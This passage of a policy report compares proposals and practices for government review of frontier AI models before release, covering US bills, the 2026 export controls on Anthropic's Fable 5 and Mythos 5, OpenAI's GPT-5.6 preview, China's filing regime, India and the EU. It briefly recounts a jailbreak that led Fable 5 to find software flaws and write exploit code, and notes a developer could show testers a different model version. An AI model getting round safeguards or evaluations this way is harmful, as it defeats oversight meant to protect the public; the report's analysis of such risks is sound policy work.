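The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the Act for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. That is fair if officials read "imminent" narrowly. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present long before any harm is near. The strength of the power would depend on how officials and courts read that definition. A determined Secretary could argue that a dangerous model awaiting release already posed such a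 risk, while a more cautious one might wait for an attack to begin.

No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That might rule out some of the informal holds on releases that the executive branch began using in 2026.

An order to stop a model is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, this would do little about copies of a published model.

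### Energy Department testing

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, September 2025) has the firmest prohibition of the published federal texts in this group. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would have to give the department its code, training data, weights and details of how it trained the system. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

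The department would have 90 days after the law passed to start the programme. Its testers would try to break a system's safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers. Some of the work would be classified. The developer would get a formal report on the risks, with recommended ways to contain them.

The bill requires a developer to participate in testing and hand over what the department asks for, but no clause requires the model to do well. A company that cooperated could apparently release a model that did badly. It might also be able to release the model before the tests were finished, because the bill does not clearly say that participation includes waiting for the report.

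The department's real leverage is its power to request information. The bill limits requests to what is "necessary to carry out the program", but sets no deadline for making them. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more, and the developer would break the law if it deployed the model without answering. This could work as an informal veto with no published standard. An open veto might be better for both sides, since the developer would at least know what it had to prove.

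Handing over weights also creates a risk, because a single break-in could expose every leading model if the department kept copies of them all. Testing the models on the developers' own computers would avoid that, but a dishonest developer might then show the testers a different version from the one it planned to sell.

Hawley and Blumenthal meant the programme to gather evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that both senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill.

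### The blocking power under discussion

The same month, a smaller group of senators discussed an explicit veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, describes talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court.

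Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A court could use that duty as a standard for judging a blocked model, although the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

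Who runs the tests may matter more than who can order a model blocked. Officials who could block a model but saw only the developer's own test results would be in much the same position as the Office in the Romney bill. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer hands over | Time limit | If the tester is late | Sanction |
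|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Public release of a top model | The model, for evaluation | A deadline set by law | The developer can release | Unspecified penalties, and no federal use without an evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Size of the company | Records and access to staff and systems | A report at least every six months | Releases continue | Up to $1 million a day |
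| Warner, July 2026 | Putting a model on the market | Weights and details of how the model runs | 21 days | The developer can release | At least $100,000 a day |
| Warner, September 2026 | Release of a new frontier model | Access to the model | 45 days | The developer can release | Action under the board's standards |
| Cantwell framework | Release of a covered model | The model, for audit | Until an audit confirms compliance | The developer waits | No release |
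| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment outside the company | Code, data, weights and training details, on request | None | Unclear | At least $1 million a day |
| Senate talks | Release of an advanced model | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The government blocks the release |

### What a deadline does

The main criticism of default release is that models can go untested if the agency has too few staff. Suppose an agency has two teams, each of which needs 30 days to evaluate a model, and the law lets developers release a model after 45 days. If twelve models arrive at once, the teams will have evaluated two and half-finished two more when the deadline passes. The other eight will go on sale without the agency having examined them.

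Critics usually reply that an open-ended review would stall releases. In the same example, the last two developers would wait 180 days. A permanent shortage of staff would be worse. Epoch AI's projections imply that developers will release an average of nearly 60 models above 10^26 FLOP a year between 2027 and 2030. Two teams could evaluate about 24 a year, so the queue would keep growing. Officials might also have little reason to hurry, because the public would blame them if a model they had approved caused a disaster, but would hardly notice if a useful model arrived late.

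Each side describes a real danger, and more staff would reduce both. With eight teams, the agency in the example could evaluate eight models in 30 days and the other four by day 60. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registration. Congress could fund evaluations the same way, so that the budget grew with the number of models. Private auditors can also expand with demand, though they are less independent of the developers than officials are.

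A developer with a worrying model might try to run out the agency's deadline by submitting the model when the agency was busiest or by answering questions slowly. The law could pause the deadline while the agency waited for an answer, and allow one extension if the agency gave reasons. It could also limit what a developer may do after a missed deadline, perhaps allowing it to sell access to vetted customers but not to publish the weights. The company could then still withdraw the model if the agency later found a serious fault.

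### The six questions

1. **What does the reviewer examine?** OpenAI, Warner, Cantwell, and Hawley and Blumenthal would all have someone examine a finished model. FRONTIER's verifiers would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. None of these proposals requires anyone to review the plan for a training run.
2. **When does the review happen?** It mostly happens after training and before release. FRONTIER's verification continues throughout, and its emergency orders could even suspend development. Few of the proposals would delay internal use.
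3. **Who decides?** Under OpenAI's blueprint the developer decides, and under FRONTIER it does so unless the Secretary of Commerce steps in. In Cantwell's framework an auditor has to confirm that the model meets the standards. The Senate negotiators would give the government a power to block, subject to the courts.
4. **By what standard?** FRONTIER compares benefits with catastrophic risks, as the pathogen panel did. Cantwell would rely on NIST's standards and Warner's second bill on the board's. Hawley and Blumenthal set no standard for passing.
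5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** CAISI could only make recommendations under OpenAI's plan. An auditor could withhold approval under Cantwell's. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model under FRONTIER or restrict it to certain users, but only by showing an imminent catastrophic risk.
6. **What happens if no answer comes?** The developer can release its model under OpenAI's blueprint, FRONTIER and both Warner bills. Under Cantwell's framework it has to wait. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves this unclear, which could encourage a bold company to release its model and a cautious one to hold it back.

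## How the US executive held back releases in 2026

The executive branch held back AI models without a new law months before senators began discussing a power to block unsafe ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews, with a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models offline, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of approved customers.

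### From Mythos to the June order

The policy change followed Anthropic's own decision to hold back a model. In April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had powerful hacking abilities, and shared it with selected partners instead of the public, The Information reports. On 5 May the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, according to the accounting firm EY.

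Trump planned to sign an executive order on such reviews on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He said, according to PBS, that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the draft allowed 90 days for a review and the final version allowed 30.

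He signed the order on 2 June. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary procedure to go with it:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
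2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks in total. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would apparently not count.

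Under another clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The voluntary procedure therefore creates no power to demand permission, but the order expressly preserves the powers agencies already had. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems.

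The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). If so, the approval offered little protection, because the government reversed it within three days.

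The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the government's concerns seriously. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything, and that when officials first called, they asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls,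 and it disabled both models for everyone.

They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to the Fox Business report, it unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the letter gave no details of the government's evidence to compare it with.

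### How an export control shut down a model at home

The control worked as follows:

1. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, this tool lets the department tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something.
2. The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get hold of an item.
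3. The department treated access to the model as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country.
4. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees.
5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

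An American engineer in Chicago could legally have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Anthropic could not tell them apart, so both lost access. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality might have kept serving its American users.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously treated remote access to cloud software as outside the rules. A customer of Anthropic has sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's powers.

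### How access returned

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Some agencies had decided it could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

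On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it down.

By then Anthropic had reviewed the Amazon report with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested both the earlier safeguards, which had led to the shutdown, and the new ones, and according to Anthropic found both extraordinarily strong.

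Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research. It kept coordinating with officials over which other partners could use Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to add them.

One difficulty throughout was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify government action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale based on four questions:

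- How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does the technique help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first question. A scale like this would give officials a clearer basis for a decision, but the companies it would affect should not write it alone.

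### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

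Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI described its case as voluntary (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and had told them who the partners were. It did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but thought agreeing was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI's tests of Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, gave some reason for caution. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the company's critical level of cyber risk.

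CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead (*Scoop*, 2026), and the model went on general release two days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

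A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The official also claimed that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order's text does not go that far.

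The table compares the three cases.

| Point | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access before the restriction | The public | Selected partners | Nobody outside testing and previews |
| How the government acted | Export control letter | Export control letter | Request from two White House offices |
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial access | None | Approved organisations, from 26 June | About 20 companies, from 26 June |
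| End of the restriction | 30 June | 30 June | 9 July |

### Who made the decisions

Other departments did not review Lutnick's letter of 12 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The government could therefore impose a licence requirement with less consultation than it would normally need to grant a licence.

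A member of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Lifting the restrictions involved more people, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who with Lutnick helped calm the dispute and later held talks with OpenAI.

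### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework the June order required was ready by its deadline at the start of August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with a group of companies on 4 August and that the companies agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish it.

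Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these details:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either of those terms.
- The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
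- Officials from several parts of the government take part, with no single office in charge.
- Open models are exempt, and the framework does not restrict them after release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This lets the government test something close to what customers will use but does little about dangers during training or internal use, such as the Hugging Face incident. Exempting open models is even harder to justify on safety grounds, because their release cannot be undone.

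The public does not know the thresholds, who counts as a trusted partner or whether allied governments can be partners (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). It is also unclear what happens if a model does badly, or if a developer releases it anyway. It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, since companies could train models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But the government could publish deadlines, appeal rights and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the tests.

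Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know little about. The framework was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

The June order does not require anyone to announce which models have been reviewed, so for later releases, such as GPT-6 Astra in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the public depends on what companies and officials choose to disclose. In July Altman expected the government's review of OpenAI's next model to go more smoothly. Anthropic's promise of early access would cover Mythos 5.2 if the model advanced the frontier enough.

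### Licensing in fact

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to licensing. He points out that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies take part because they saw what happened to Anthropic. A request that comes two weeks after the shutdown of a rival's best model is hard to refuse, even if it has no legal force.

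Kessler's testimony supports this. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the June order's procedure. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, also doubts that a company could refuse to cooperate once the White House had decided its model was a security risk, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

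Conner worries most about abuse. An administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or delay a company's release while a rival in which the president had invested went ahead. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Without a published standard, the government has difficulty showing that the export controls were not retaliation, though the dispute does not prove that they were.

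The administration says that companies remain free to release their models, and that it used its legal powers only once, against a company that had responded badly to a security risk. Lutnick withdrew the controls once his department was satisfied with the safeguards. Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal basis, but thinks the reported hacking abilities of these models gave the government some factual grounds for fearing that foreign military intelligence would exploit them.

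There is also a good case for acting quickly in an emergency. On 12 June officials believed that people could get past the safeguards of a powerful hacking model already available to hundreds of millions. A new regulation could take months and a new law longer, and attackers could meanwhile have used the model to break into hospitals or banks. A mistaken shutdown can be reversed within days, but a successful attack on a power grid might kill people. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give presidents temporary power to restrict models.

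However, a shutdown also creates security risks. When Fable 5 went offline, developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and some companies switched to cheaper Chinese models. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own systems lost access to it too.

The emergency argument is strongest for the first few days. It is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks without publishing the evidence, and weaker still for holding back GPT-5.6, which the public did not yet have. The government could have acted just as quickly on 12 June and then explained its reasons, set an expiry date for the restriction and allowed a prompt appeal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work roughly this way.

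"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the system for the few companies at the frontier, but not for the rest of the industry. The June letter imposed an actual licence requirement, though only for foreign users. GPT-5.6 went through something close to pre-approval, since OpenAI waited for an answer and changed its product to get one, but no rule required it to do either. The framework exempts open models and probably leaves out many companies with less advanced models.

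Anthropic and OpenAI both disliked this case-by-case approach and asked for a formal process. Anthropic went further and supported a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The September accord

On 29 September the administration turned to self-regulation. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

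The accord commits the companies to monitor their models internally, undergo independent audits and have their boards oversee the work. It leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). These duties resemble parts of SB 53 and the Illinois law, but the accord imposes no fines.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution". Courts normally enforce a constitution, but a company that broke this accord would mainly risk its reputation and the president's anger. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more bluntly: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

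The government could still hold back a model after the accord. The Commerce Department could send another letter, unless a court stopped it. Companies had publicly agreed in the accord to police themselves, but the August framework, their secret agreement to let the government examine models before release, remained in place.

### The six questions

1. **What does the reviewer examine?** The government examines a finished or nearly finished model and its safeguards, mainly for hacking abilities. None of these procedures covers the plan for a training run.
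2. **When does the review happen?** Under the framework it happens in the 30 days before release. GPT-5.6 had further tests during its limited preview, and the government restricted Fable 5 after the public already had it.
3. **Who decides?** The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers. Lutnick imposed and lifted the export controls, while two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Under the framework, several officials share the review. The pathogen panel's members were also anonymous, but HHS published its criteria and procedure.
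4. **By what standard?** No public standard exists. The export control letter referred to the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and the framework reportedly refers to national security risks without defining them.
5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** Officially, nobody can refuse a release under the voluntary framework. In practice the government has limited who could use a model and obtained changes to safeguards, and it can threaten export controls if a company does not cooperate.
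6. **What happens if no answer comes?** Under the export controls, both models would have stayed unavailable to foreign users indefinitely. Under the June order a developer can legally release its model after 30 days without an answer, but after what happened to Fable 5 it might prefer to wait.

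## Approval rules in China and India, and the European alternative

Since 2023, companies in China have needed an official filing number before offering most AI chatbots to the public. In March 2024, India demanded that companies get government permission for some models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to notify it and manage the risks, but they don't need approval to release the models.

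### A filing that works like a licence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

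That wording does not require the provider to wait. The Measures refer to an older procedure for recommendation algorithms, under which companies file within ten working days of starting a service. Officials then built a much stricter procedure for generative AI alongside the old one. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the new procedure in 2024. One said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

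Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial branch of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares a safety report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It submits these with two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without.
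4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. If the service passes, it gets a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start a new filing.

The account without filters lets officials see what the model does when its outer safeguards fail. The Office in the Romney bill would have relied mainly on developers' own tests and might never have learned this.

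An app that only calls a model with a filing number needs a simpler registration with the local regulator.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many firms now only have to register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A company never formally fails, since it can always adjust its model and try again, but one that has been through five rounds without getting a registration number is in much the same position as one that has been refused.

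Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the regulator may take down public services that have not completed the filing, especially those with many users or illegal content.

### What a model has to pass

State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard behind the filing, in force since November 2025. Its main tests have these pass marks:

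| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions meant to draw out harmful content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
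| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The last test stops a company from making its model refuse everything sensitive, because the questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Companies have prepared far more questions than the minimum. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal story, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the number at 20,000 to 70,000.

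An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

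None of the 31 specifically covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Instructions for making nerve gas would presumably count as endangering national security or people's health, but no rule requires a question about them. The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for models that could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard's requirements omit the warning.

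The pass mark would also be far too low for such dangers. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on one risk, the minimum for each risk in the political and discrimination categories. A model that gave harmful answers to all 50 and answered the rest safely would score 97.5 percent and pass. An average score may be good enough for defamation, where one bad answer does limited damage, but one useful answer could be enough to help someone build a biological weapon.

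Training a model in China needs no permission. The draft of April 2023 was broader, but the final Measures exclude research, development and internal use that involve no service to the public. According to *平衡与发展*, a law firm's analysis (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), this greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models. A company that plans a public service still has to consider the filing early, because it must have lawful sources for its training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. But officials check this after training, and a company can make a model as powerful as it likes if it keeps the model internal.

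### How long it takes, and how many get through

The Measures set no deadline for the regulator. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and a local registration takes two to three. These figures are rough, and Bit Wise found that the procedure varied between companies and kept changing.

Apple's experience shows how long it can take to enter the Chinese market, though the review probably accounts for only part of the delay, since Apple also had to find Chinese partners. Chinese regulators approved Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba reportedly as its partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In October, nearly two years after launching it elsewhere, Apple had still not released it in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for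 use in Apple Intelligence in China*).

The number of filed services has grown quickly:

- By the end of 2024 it was 302 (MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025)).
- By the end of 2025 it was 748 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)).
- By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally (Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026)).

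The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many services failed or gave up. Bit Wise cites an estimate from May 2024 that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed the filing. That is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

The regulator has had trouble keeping up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was considering reserving the thorough review for a smaller number of high-risk models. Some officials also worry about holding back innovation, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). The rules may change, because China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on an AI law (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026)).

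### India's two weeks

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report within 15 days on the steps they had taken. A week earlier, the government had criticised Google over its Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

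Start-up founders and investors objected that waiting for officials would hold back Indian companies. Lawyers doubted that a ministry could use an advisory to require permission when the rules it relied on did not. The minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on social media that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, but its text did not exempt them. It also didn't specify how much testing was enough, how to apply, or how long a decision would take.

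The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Platforms were still supposed to label unreliable models and warn users about them, for example with a pop-up. They were also supposed to keep AI from producing unlawful content, discriminating or threatening elections, and to mark deepfakes so that people could trace them.

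No official reviewed a model under the first advisory, so its failure is weak evidence about approval in general. The ministry asked companies to apply before it had anyone to read the applications. If the scheme had been better prepared, critics would have had to argue about the burdens it imposed rather than what it lacked.

### Europe's duties without approval

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends, but the developer can continue without waiting for a reply.

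The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. It asks developers to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Of these, China's list includes only manipulation. Developers that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release, but the Office does not have to approve it.

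These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

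The power to withdraw a model makes the European system stronger than simple notification, but the Commission may use it only after customers have had the model for weeks. Withdrawal then could work for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, but not for one with published weights.

The United Kingdom has promised something similar. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new Labour government repeated the proposal in vaguer terms that July. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, and it cannot block their release.

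### Could a frontier regulator copy China?

China admitted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month. That is roughly ten times the rate at which Epoch AI expects models above 10^26 FLOP to appear. A government could therefore handle the number of applications if it was willing to pay for the staff. The filing rule also did not stop China's industry from advancing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a breakthrough by the Chinese company DeepSeek, more than a year after the Measures took effect, that changed the government's view of China's position in AI. However, the rule exempted training, and the government was loosening other restrictions on technology companies at the time.

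The comparison is less encouraging on workload. Officials can check a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden content fairly quickly, and software can do much of the checking. Finding out whether a model could help a skilled attacker break into a power grid takes specialists, realistic tests and probably several weeks. A regulator that can process 50 chatbots a month might manage only a few such evaluations with the same staff.

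China's record also cannot show whether approval prevents catastrophes. China has had no AI catastrophe since 2023, but neither have countries without an approval rule. A model could pass every test in the standard and still be very good at hacking, and the exemption for internal use would let its developer run it for months before anyone in government saw it. The European rules do cover dangers of this kind, but the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months.

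The parts of the Chinese procedure most worth copying are access before release, a test account without filters, and the power to make a company change its model. The US executive branch's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI have included rough versions of all three. In China, though, a company at least knows in advance which documents to submit and most of the scores it needs to pass.

### The six questions

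1. **What does the reviewer examine?** The CAC examines a finished model, the public service built on it and records of its training data. It does not examine plans for a training run.
2. **When does the review happen?** It happens after training and before the public gets access. After an important update, the standard requires the company to assess the model again itself.
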